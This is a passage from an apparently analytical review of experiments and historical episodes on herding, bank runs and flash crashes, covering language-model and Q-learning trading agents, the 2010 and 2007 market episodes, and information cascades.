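The R1 agents all redeemed when the fundamental was below 0.50 and all stayed when it was above 0.76. In between, they disagreed, even though they were copies with identical prompts. At 0.55, agents stayed if they expected the others to choose the better outcome. They redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, thought the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or wanted to avoid the worst case. They disagreed about what the other investors would do, which the prompt gave them no way to settle, but they agreed on the arithmetic. In the version with default risk, for example, their written reasoning correctly put the break-even point at 20 other redemptions when the fundamental was 0.60.

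This split is surprising because copies of one model often behave too much alike. Anand and colleagues attribute it to tiny numerical differences between queries, which can lead the model to a different line of reasoning when several are equally defensible. The split does less damage to the fund than a full run would. At a fundamental of 0.55, all fifty investors together receive about 49.4 if half of the active investors redeem, compared with 43.75 in a full run. But it would have been hard to predict how many investors would redeem.

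### Recognising the game

With private signals, the disagreement disappeared. When the fundamental was 0.55 and signal errors were at most 0.05, all thirty R1 agents reasoned that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff, and then worked out the cutoff. In the round that Anand and colleagues describe in detail, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed.

This is close to the theory. The formula implies that 21 or 22 of the thirty agents should redeem on average, and chance variation in the signals would typically shift that by two or three. Sixteen redemptions would be about average for a cutoff of 0.553. A single round can't show whether the agents were slightly less prone to panic than the theory predicts or just drew good signals.

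It is also unclear how far the result would carry over to a real fund. The prompt with private signals described a textbook global game, including the exact distribution of the errors, and some agents identified it as one in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues argue that the agents were not recalling a known solution, because they disagreed when the fundamental was public. But the public version has two equilibria, so the agents could disagree there and still have recalled the single published solution to the version with private signals.

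Rewording the problem would help separate reasoning from recall, but Anand and colleagues reworded only the version with a known fundamental. Telling the story in ordinary language, without equations, made little difference. A neutral prompt that didn't mention funds or investors led to fewer redemptions, because more agents expected the others to choose the better outcome. The researchers suspect that talk of money makes the model more cautious, but they did not test this.

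### When trial and error teaches agents to run

Default risk should not affect investors who care only about average returns. In this version of the game, the fund returns 2 per unit with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average return is still 2θ. The R1 agents calculated the average and behaved as before. The Q-learners kept redeeming at fundamentals of up to about 0.85, where staying was better regardless of what the others did.

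Q-learners respond to what they have recently earned, so a run of bad luck can mislead them. Suppose the fundamental is 0.80 and everyone stays. Staying pays 1.60 on average and redeeming pays 1. Each default cuts an agent's estimate for staying by a tenth, so five in a row would lower it from 1.60 to 0.94, and the agent would switch to redeeming. It updates only the estimate for the action it takes, so it can discover its error only through random trials, which become rare. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one again. The agent's redemptions also reduce what the others earn by staying, which makes them more likely to switch.

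Three further tests support this explanation. In the first, investors who stayed recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, and the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.20, to below 0.76. In the second, every investor was active and the fund could run out of money. That point rose from about 0.85 to 0.95, even though redeeming had become risky too. The third test varied how strongly the agents reacted to each new result. At a fundamental of 0.80, agents at every setting first learned to stay. Those that reacted strongly drifted back to full redemption, while those that reacted most weakly were still staying when training ended.

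Noisy private signals had a similar but milder effect. Some agents received bad signals and redeemed. This lowered the earnings of those who stayed, so more of them learned to redeem. Redemptions settled at an intermediate level instead of spreading to everyone.

The results show how this algorithm can fail, but a firm would have some control over whether it does. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that continued experimentation would correct the false lesson, but they consider it too expensive to be realistic. They didn't mix Q-learners with language models, so it is not known whether a few agents that calculate averages correctly would steady the rest.

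### Two learners attacking a currency

*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024), an earlier experiment, used Q-learners in a different game. Two speculators decide simultaneously whether to attack a currency peg at a cost of 18. The fundamental, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, measures the pressure on the peg, so here a high value encourages attacks. A successful attack earns the fundamental minus the cost, and a failed one loses the cost. If the fundamental is between 0 and 100, an attack succeeds only if both speculators take part. Above 100, one attacker is enough. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

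When the fundamental stayed fixed, so that agents could learn its value, they nearly always attacked if it was clearly above 36 and rarely attacked if it was below. At 36, a speculator breaks even if it thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not, because half of 36 covers the cost of attacking. The marginal agent in a global game with two players holds this same belief. People coordinated much less reliably in a laboratory study by Jeongbin Kim and Thomas Palfrey that Yang uses for comparison. Pairs made matching choices about 60 percent of the time, and only about a fifth of those matches were on the risky action.

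Yang then gave each agent a private signal and compared the thresholds above which agents attacked with the thresholds of people in an experiment by Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino. The last three columns of the table show how often both speculators would attack if they followed these thresholds exactly.

| Standard deviation of signal error | Theory | Q-learners | People | Both attack, theory | Both attack, Q-learners | Both attack, people |
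|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 27.6 | 61% | 61% | 67% |
| 10 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 40.2 | 62% | 58% | 53% |
| 20 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 35.8 | 65% | 59% | 52% |

Yang's introduction is inconsistent about how signal accuracy affects the risk of a crisis, but the measured thresholds clearly show that noisier signals lowered the Q-learners' threshold, so each agent attacked more readily. Yang concludes that noisier signals make crises more likely and recommends giving AI traders accurate private information. The thresholds alone don't show that crises become more likely, because the agents' signals also differ more often when they are noisier. The chance that both agents attack hardly changes, from 61 to 59 percent.

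The comparison with people is more reliable. People became much more cautious as their signals got worse, which Szkup and Trevino attribute to pessimism about whether the other person would attack. The Q-learners did not become much more cautious, so they attacked together less often than people when signals were accurate and more often when signals were poor.

Even the direction of the Q-learners' response to noise depends on how they were trained. In the main experiment, they moved their estimates 1 percent of the way towards each new result. When Yang raised this to 10 percent, the rate that Anand and colleagues used, noise made the agents more cautious, and their threshold rose from 41.8 with the most accurate signals reported to 63.2 with the least accurate.

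The Q-learners in both studies leaned towards the action with a fixed payoff. For a currency speculator, that means not attacking, and for a fund investor it means redeeming. With noisy signals, Yang's agents attacked less readily than the theory predicts, while those of Anand and colleagues ran more readily. The same tendency can therefore prevent a speculative attack but cause a run on a fund.

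### Public signals and irrelevant news

Yang also tested what happens when both agents see the same noisy signal. With the least accurate signals, the Q-learners' threshold was 32.4, compared with 26.8 when signals were private, and it varied more from one session to the next. Yang infers that public information makes crises less likely in noisy conditions but harder to predict. However, two agents that see the same signal and use the same threshold always make the same choice. By the calculation behind the table, they would both attack about 63 percent of the time despite the higher threshold, compared with 59 percent with private signals.

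People responded differently in a 2004 experiment by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels. In one treatment, their average threshold fell from 41.8 with private signals to 37.6 with public ones, and varied less. Given a public and a private signal of equal quality, Yang's agents gave slightly more weight to the public one, as people do.

In a final set of runs, Yang replaced the signals with random numbers unrelated to the currency. When both agents saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. This is what agents should do if they ignore the number. Given the distribution of the fundamental, attacking with no information earns about 36 on average if the other agent also attacks, and about 2 even if it never does. Yang counts the attacks as coordination on irrelevant news, but the runs in which each agent saw its own random number are better evidence of a problem.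 When those numbers varied widely, agents sometimes learned to attack at low values and hold back at high ones, although the numbers were meaningless.

### Reasoning about others or extending a trend

Real investors can also look at history, and an agent that only extends recent trends may miss the point at which others change course. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models reason from the rules of a game or extend past trends. Fifty agents repeatedly decided whether to join a project. Each had its own private value for taking part, and everyone who joined earned more as others joined. A public price changed every round. The equilibrium number of participants depends only on the current price, so the order of the prices should not affect an agent that reasons from the rules.

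The researchers used the same six prices in four orders. The table shows how far GPT-5 agents typically were from the equilibrium number of participants. Each extra participant added three times as much to the others' payoffs under strong dependence as under weak dependence.

| Order of prices | Weak dependence, no history | Weak dependence, three rounds of history | Strong dependence, three rounds of history |
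|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Swings that narrow | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Swings that widen | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents extrapolated, because history helped when prices followed a trend and largely stopped helping when prices jumped around. Their figures only partly support this, since history also cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3 when the swings widened. Agents that cannot see earlier rounds should do equally well whatever the order of prices, yet without history the gap ranged from 6.2 to 17.2. Either something besides history differed between the runs or the results are very noisy.

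Agents did worse under strong dependence in every order. This is partly because the design confined prices to a third of the range, so the same small misjudgement of a price had three times the effect on participation. The experiment shows that agents often missed the equilibrium when they had to predict one another, but it doesn't show that they were extending trends. Qwen3-Plus agents were further from the equilibrium than GPT-5 agents in most conditions.

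Language models set off runs in games with several rounds. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave 15 depositors twelve rounds in which to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they left their money in. The depositors could not communicate and saw the bank's condition one round late. Each of seven models played the game five times, and 27 of the 35 banks failed. With four of the models, the bank failed every time. In a similar game with eight lenders and one borrower, 29 of 35 borrowers defaulted.

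The simulation may have inflated these failures by asking each agent for a probability of withdrawing and then using that probability to draw its action at random. A depositor that gave only a 5 percent probability in every round would still have a 46 percent chance of leaving within twelve rounds. Some banks may therefore have started to fail because of chance withdrawals, which then gave the other depositors good reason to leave.

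### Cutoffs that are too high or too low

If agents settle on a cutoff above the efficient one, they destroy sound funds. Suppose a thousand funds have fundamentals spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.572, investors run on about 72 funds that would have paid them more if they had stayed. If they keep redeeming up to 0.85, as the Q-learners did under default risk, they run on 350 such funds.

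Investors who settle below 0.50 make the opposite mistake and stay in funds they should leave, but this costs them less. At a fundamental of 0.45, each active investor receives 0.90 instead of 1, and the passive investors gain because the fund avoids selling assets at a discount.

A cutoff between 0.50 and 0.572 would be better for everyone than the equilibrium, but it would not last among agents that reason carefully. Suppose all thirty investors redeem only below 0.52. An investor whose signal is exactly 0.52 thinks that every number of redemptions is equally likely, so it expects about 0.91 from staying and does better by redeeming. Investors just above the cutoff reach the same conclusion, so the cutoff moves back up towards 0.572. In this game, agents that are better at predicting one another can cause more panic. The R1 agents did best as a group with the neutral prompt, when more of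 them expected the others to stay.

Yang's two speculators would both profit from attacking a currency together whenever the fundamental is above 18, but with accurate signals, in theory they wait until it reaches about 36. Between those values, their failure to coordinate loses them a profit but protects the peg.

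## What flash crashes show about hidden positions

Researchers have reconstructed two episodes in which American share prices moved violently without matching news about the companies. In August 2007, funds that picked shares using computer models lost heavily in a week when the overall market changed little. On May 6, 2010, almost the whole market plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Traders could not see one another's positions in either case, but this explains much more of what happened in 2007 than in 2010.

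### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The 2010 crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of the two responsible regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on it that September. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary. All times are New York time.

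| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, arbitrageurs and longer-term investors buy; the high-frequency traders build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
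| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The sell program ends |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The market was already fragile. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled it all day, and by 2:30 p.m. standing orders to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

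The mutual fund group, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, was hedging shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program's target for the next minute is about 900. If a few firms then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the target rises to 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. In the group's previous sale on this scale, which combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

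By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the level that morning. The exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a cascade of orders would push the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then set a reopening price by auction.

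Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell use software that stops trading when prices move beyond preset limits, and much of it stopped at about 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and how much risk their firms already carried. Some firms returned with less attractive prices and others stayed out. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which firms post only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes a passage reporting that shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of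 2:40.

### The accounts of the fast traders

The CFTC's confidential records identify the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used these records in *The Flash Crash* to follow more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, they classified the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers.

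The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or before it. In the 13 minutes up to the pause, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, five times what the two groups were prepared to hold. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the difference, which is how the fall spread from futures to shares.

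Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how high-frequency traders' holdings normally moved with the price from second to second, and found no significant change while the price was falling. The pattern did change for the market makers, but they still held the contracts they had bought until after the pause. Sixteen high-frequency accounts running their ordinary strategies can therefore be part of a crash if someone else's order is large enough. The comparison can't show how much they contributed, because prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim.

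A standing offer commits its owner to a trade before they have seen the latest trades, so a faster trader can exploit it. Trading records from the days before the crash show that high-frequency traders made 34 percent of the purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell. Their share was 58 percent among the last 100 contracts before the lowest offer rose, and 15 percent among the first 100 afterwards. They seem to have bought from slower traders who had not yet withdrawn outdated offers.

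### Disputes over the cause

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year, but his plea did not settle whether his spoofing contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues had the full record of standing E-mini orders, to the millisecond. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, and on the days they tested, such imbalances had almost no relation to later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' account consistent with the data, although they cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders.

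Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the mutual fund group's program never sold aggressively, because it only offered contracts and waited for buyers. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen obtained the group's trading records, which showed that half its orders were market orders, meaning orders to trade immediately at the best available price.

In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose a different weak point, the link between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that holds the same shares. Traders normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article on the research, Yueshen writes that this link failed before prices collapsed, and that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. When the gap was widest, the E-mini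 was on sale for over 1 percent less than buyers were offering for SPY. The mutual fund group was then selling to only part of the market's buyers. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, when the E-mini was still cheap relative to SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling at poor prices cost the group between $99 million and $230 million. They call their evidence suggestive, and it is compatible with the regulators' view that the sale started the trouble.

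It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned when they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues describe this explanation as tentative, and the pause and the labelling happened too close together for the data to have separated their effects.

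### What traders could see in 2010

The size of the mutual fund group's order and the rule that tied its sales to volume were private. Each high-frequency trader's holdings were also private, since the exchange does not disclose who places orders. But throughout the crash, everyone could see prices, completed trades and the standing orders at the ten nearest price levels on each side, and they reacted to these within seconds.

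The crash as a whole was therefore a series of reactions rather than a simultaneous move. The selling program responded to volume that its own sales had helped create, and high-frequency traders responded to a fall that their selling deepened. The crash is mainly evidence about feedback and how quickly buyers can disappear. It would probably have been milder if others had known that a single investor was hedging and had 75,000 contracts to sell, but a program that ignored the price could have caused trouble even if everyone had known.

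The withdrawal from individual shares more closely resembles a simultaneous move. Many firms' software reached its limits at about the same time, and each firm then decided whether to return without knowing what the others would do. Firms had more reason to stay out if others did too, which makes these choices strategic complements, as in a run on a fund. Several firms also told regulators that, because so many kinds of shares were falling together, they feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. They mistook other traders' sales for a sign of bad news.

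### The funds of August 2007

The earlier episode is a closer match for agents that act on private information without knowing the total. It affected market-neutral funds, which buy shares they expect to do relatively well and sell short (borrow and sell) those they expect to do badly. If their forecasts are right, they make money whether the market rises or falls. The profit on each dollar of shares is small, so they borrow to hold much larger positions than their capital would allow.

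Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconstructed the losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They could not see what the funds held, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With N shares, the position in each is

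−(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ N,

so the biggest losers become the biggest purchases. The table shows the strategy's returns with one dollar of purchases and one dollar of short sales for each dollar of capital, and with four dollars of each.

| Day in August 2007 | $2 of positions per dollar of capital | $8 of positions per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
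| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With the larger positions, an investor who got out on Thursday evening had lost 25 percent in three days, while one who held on until Friday evening had lost 7 percent.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce risk after losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and buying back its short positions pushed up the prices of shares it had bet against. Other funds with similar portfolios then lost money, even if nothing had happened to the companies. Some had borrowed so much, or had such strict loss limits, that they also had to cut their positions, which moved the same prices further.

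The rebound on Friday supports this account, since shares that fell on bad company news would have had no obvious reason to recover together. In a second study in 2011, Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares and concluded that funds had started to reduce such positions in July. They also used records of individual trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy, which lost money that week but made money before and after. They infer that firms which normally absorb temporary selling stopped doing so on August 8. All this evidence is indirect, because it shows which portfolios would have lost money but not who sold first.

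### Why hidden positions mattered more in 2007

Each fund kept its holdings, debts and method for choosing shares private. The funds could see prices, but could not tell from them how much money had gone into the same trades. They built their positions over months or years, but because none could see the total, they were in effect moving simultaneously.

While funds were buying, their choices were strategic substitutes. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, before trading costs. Competition for the same trades probably contributed to the decline, though markets also changed in other ways. Funds that wanted to maintain their profits had to borrow more, which left them less able to hold their positions through a loss.

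Once losses began, each fund's selling gave the others more reason to sell. A fund that had lost 5 percent by lunchtime could not easily tell whether its method had stopped working or a rival was being forced to sell, because prices could look the same in both cases. It should get out in the first case and hold on or even buy more in the second. Knowing the total size and borrowing of similar funds would have helped managers tell the difference, and might have discouraged some from joining the trade. It would not have saved a fund whose lenders were already demanding repayment.

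The funds sold over several days, which gave them time to see prices and respond, so the second stage was not simultaneous. As in 2010, the feedback ran through public prices. But in 2007, the hidden total of the funds' positions had made the market fragile long before anyone started to sell.

### How many language-model agents make a crash

Neither episode involved language models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured language models' decisions, then put many copies of those decisions into a simulated market to study what such agents might do.

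Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each faced 108 market situations three times. In each situation the model held 300 shares and saw recent prices and its own profit or loss. Half of the situations also included a false, unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time, and the models nearly always sold all their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

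The simulated market trades one stock, whose true value is always $100, for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar below. Each agent holds 300 shares. The agents act at staggered times, and each decides once every four minutes because a widely copied trading design took about that long to reach a decision. Wang and Saxena count a fall to at least 5 percent below the true value as a flash crash.

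In this market, whether correlation leads to a crash depends on the number of agents. The headline, which reached about 93 percent of agents, caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used.

A short calculation explains these numbers. While selling continues at a steady rate, the price settles where value traders buy as fast as others sell, so the fall in dollars is the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. In another test, a seller unconnected to the agents sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated fall was 2.6 percent. If 400 DeepSeek agents all respond to the headline within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of $5.80. The simulated price fell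 further, by an average of 9.6 percent at its lowest point, because the orders arrive unevenly in blocks of 300 and the price reacts up to five times as strongly when it has been volatile.

The threshold therefore depends heavily on how easily the market absorbs sales. Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time and ran each setting 30 times. The table shows how often the headline caused a crash among DeepSeek agents in each setting.

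| Assumption | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 93% | 100% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Price reacts half as strongly | 13% | 100% |
| No extra reaction when volatile | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides at its own interval of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Spreading decisions over time made the largest difference with 400 agents, but with 600 agents a crash still occurred in 97 percent of runs. Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the headline because all three tended to sell in response to it.

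In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a near-certain crash rose in proportion, to about 600, 1,500 and 3,000. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is only about 1 percent of the agent accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But each simulated agent held $30,000 of the same stock, while the average Robinhood agent account held less than $2,000 in total that autumn. The 1,500 simulated positions would be worth $45 million, or about 18 percent of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts, invested in one company. In the standard market, 300 agents hold $9 million, a more plausible sum but still a lot for one stock.

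The agents could also cause a crash or make one worse without any false news. When the unrelated seller pushed the price down by 2.6 percent, 300 DeepSeek agents turned this into a crash in 94 percent of runs, because they sold once they were losing money. A larger sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent on its own, about the size of the 2010 crash, and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna agents had no effect in either test because they ignored price changes. These results are less certain than those for the headline because they rest on nine answers from each model in each situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, the crash rate for 300 DeepSeek agents after the smaller sale ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

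Loss limits had opposite effects depending on what they made an agent do. When agents stopped trading after losing 3 percent, they no longer deepened the larger fall. When they sold everything at that point, the price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs, because each group's sales pushed the next group past its limit. Khandani and Lo suspected a similar chain of forced sales in 2007. A freeze on new orders after a sharp fall, which operated without using the model, cut the average maximum fall after the headline from about 9.6 percent to 1.1 percent.

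The simulation provides little evidence about private signals because all the agents that reacted to the headline had read the same false report. It tests what happens when agents share an error, as did the misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' market. The agents could see the current price before deciding. In one check, Luna made each decision live, with prices that other agents had already moved, and 200 agents still caused a crash in nine runs out of ten. Seeing the price did not help them because they took the headline as a reason to sell at almost any price. They could not see that hundreds of others were about to sell for the same reason.

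### Whether it has happened

As of late 2026, there appears to be no documented market crash attributed to language-model agents. Wang and Saxena collect older cases, namely hoaxes that moved markets and the 2010 flash crash. In 2013, for example, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost $136 billion within minutes as automated systems reacted. Those systems were not language-model agents, but the episode shows that one false report can set off many programs at once.

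Wang and Saxena replayed that tweet to their three models. Luna almost always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation, and DeepSeek almost always sold. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions when the tweet named Barack Obama, and many of its replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. It sold in 96 percent when "the President" replaced the name. Gemini held back largely because it recognized the original incident, which would not protect it from a new hoax.

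Official concern so far is about what could happen. Wang and Saxena cite a mid-2026 Bank of England warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also cite 13 questions about correlated trading and herding that Democrats on a congressional committee sent to the SEC in June. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, use a mathematical theory to argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk created when many agents share one model. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real market data as the main unsolved problem.

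A small crash could also have escaped notice. In 2010, regulators needed almost five months and confidential account records to explain a widely publicized crash. A thinly traded share that drops 8 percent and recovers within minutes may get no such investigation, and public trade records do not show whether a language model placed the orders.

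## Making agents act in turn

If agents do badly because they cannot see one another's choices, one remedy is to have them choose one after another. This works well in a crowding game. When two agents notice an underpriced share with room for one buyer, the second sees that the first has bought and stays out, so the pair earns 4 instead of nothing on average. If people decided in turn whether to go to the El Farol bar and could see the count, the first 59 would go and the other 41 would stay home. But the order determines who gains, so everyone wants to choose early.

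Taking turns also lets agents learn from one another, since an agent that buys has probably received a good signal. But agents may start copying earlier choices instead of acting on their own signals, which is called an information cascade. Their choices then reveal nothing about their signals, which limits how much later agents can learn.

### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee described this problem in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper. In the share example, the price is fixed at $50 and the share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing. Each agent again has an independent signal that is right 60 percent of the time, but the agents now act one at a time and see all earlier trades. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

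The first agent buys if its signal is good and sells if it is bad, so everyone can tell which it received. The second agent also follows its own signal, because a signal that disagrees with the first only balances the evidence. If both buy, the third agent knows of two good signals. If its own signal is bad, good signals still outnumber bad ones by one, so it values the share at $60 and buys. It would have bought with either signal, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its purchase. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

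If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the third starts afresh. Each pair has a 0.36 chance of both being right, a 0.16 chance of both being wrong and a 0.48 chance of disagreeing. A cascade starts with the first pair that agrees, so the probability that it is wrong is

0.16 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or about 31 percent.

More than 97 percent of the time, at least one of the first five pairs agrees. The table compares the risk of a wrong cascade with the risk that a majority is wrong when 101 agents act simultaneously on their own signals.

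| Accuracy of each signal | One agent alone is wrong | Cascade is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 75% | 25% | 10% | Almost never |

The risk of a wrong cascade depends on what agents do when the evidence is balanced. In the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that agents toss a coin. This makes the second agent's choice less informative and raises the risk to 37 percent when each signal is correct 60 percent of the time.

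Acting in turn helps the agents but leaves an observer with less information. Each agent is right about 69 percent of the time when they act in turn, compared with 60 percent when they act simultaneously. But someone who watches a thousand agents trade in turn can be only 69 percent sure of the answer, while a simultaneous vote by 101 agents would make that person about 98 percent sure. Agents who follow the first agreeing pair add no evidence, even though a long row of identical choices looks overwhelming.

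Cascades are fragile. If a public report as reliable as one private signal contradicts the cascade, the next agent whose private signal agrees with the report has balanced evidence and follows its own signal instead of the cascade.

### Choosing the order

A slightly better-informed agent can make the whole group less accurate by going first. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 61 percent of the time and everyone knows this. All the later agents should then copy the first agent, even if their own signals point to a different choice. The whole group is wrong 39 percent of the time instead of 31. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected members from swaying the others. A group that mixes strong and weak AI models could similarly have the weaker models act first.

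A better arrangement combines simultaneous and sequential choice. If 101 of a thousand agents choose simultaneously and the other 899 see the result before choosing, the later agents are right about 98 percent of the time, and the average over all thousand is about 94 percent. The first 101 are worse off than they would be in a cascade, so they may need a reward for going first. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a related 2011 result by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which a few agents at random positions cannot see anyone else's choice. They call these agents "sacrificial lambs". These agents become rarer as the sequence grows, but their choices keep adding independent evidence, and the others eventually learn the truth.

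All these gains require independent signals. Copies of one model that share most of their errors have little to pool, so a cascade among them wastes little information.

Crowding can also interrupt a cascade. Suppose an agent earns 1 for choosing the better of two options and loses 0.1 for each earlier agent that chose the same option. Agents copy one another until the popular option is so crowded that someone with a contrary signal prefers the other one. That choice reveals the signal, and learning resumes. Eventually agents become nearly certain which option is better and alternate between the two, keeping the better one nine or ten agents ahead. Erik Eyster and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a group comes arbitrarily close to learning the truth as the crowding penalty becomes very small. But if the penalty depends on the proportion of agents who chose an option instead of their number,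 it cannot keep growing, and wrong cascades can last.

### When moving prices prevent cascades

The share-buying cascade depended on the price staying at $50. If dealers instead raise the price to reflect what each purchase reveals, it reaches about $69 after two purchases. A third agent with a bad signal values the share at $60 and sells, while one with a good signal values it at $77 and buys. The trade again depends on the agent's signal, so the next agent can learn from it.

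Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that price adjustment prevents herding when traders have private information only about how some event affects the asset's value. In their basic model, the price converges to the true value as trades accumulate. The model also needs some traders who buy and sell for reasons other than private information, because dealers who met only better-informed traders would always lose money and refuse to trade.

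The protection weakens when dealers are unsure about more than the asset's value. If they don't know whether any event has happened, they adjust the price cautiously. Informed traders, who do know, may learn more than dealers from the same trades and start following the trend against their own signals. Prices need not be badly wrong, because dealers discount trades made during herding. But if dealers are also unsure how well informed the traders are, Avery and Zemsky find that herding can cause significant mispricing in the short run. This last case seems the most relevant to AI agents, since an observer may not know whether a hundred purchases reflect a hundred investigations or one model's reading of a single article.

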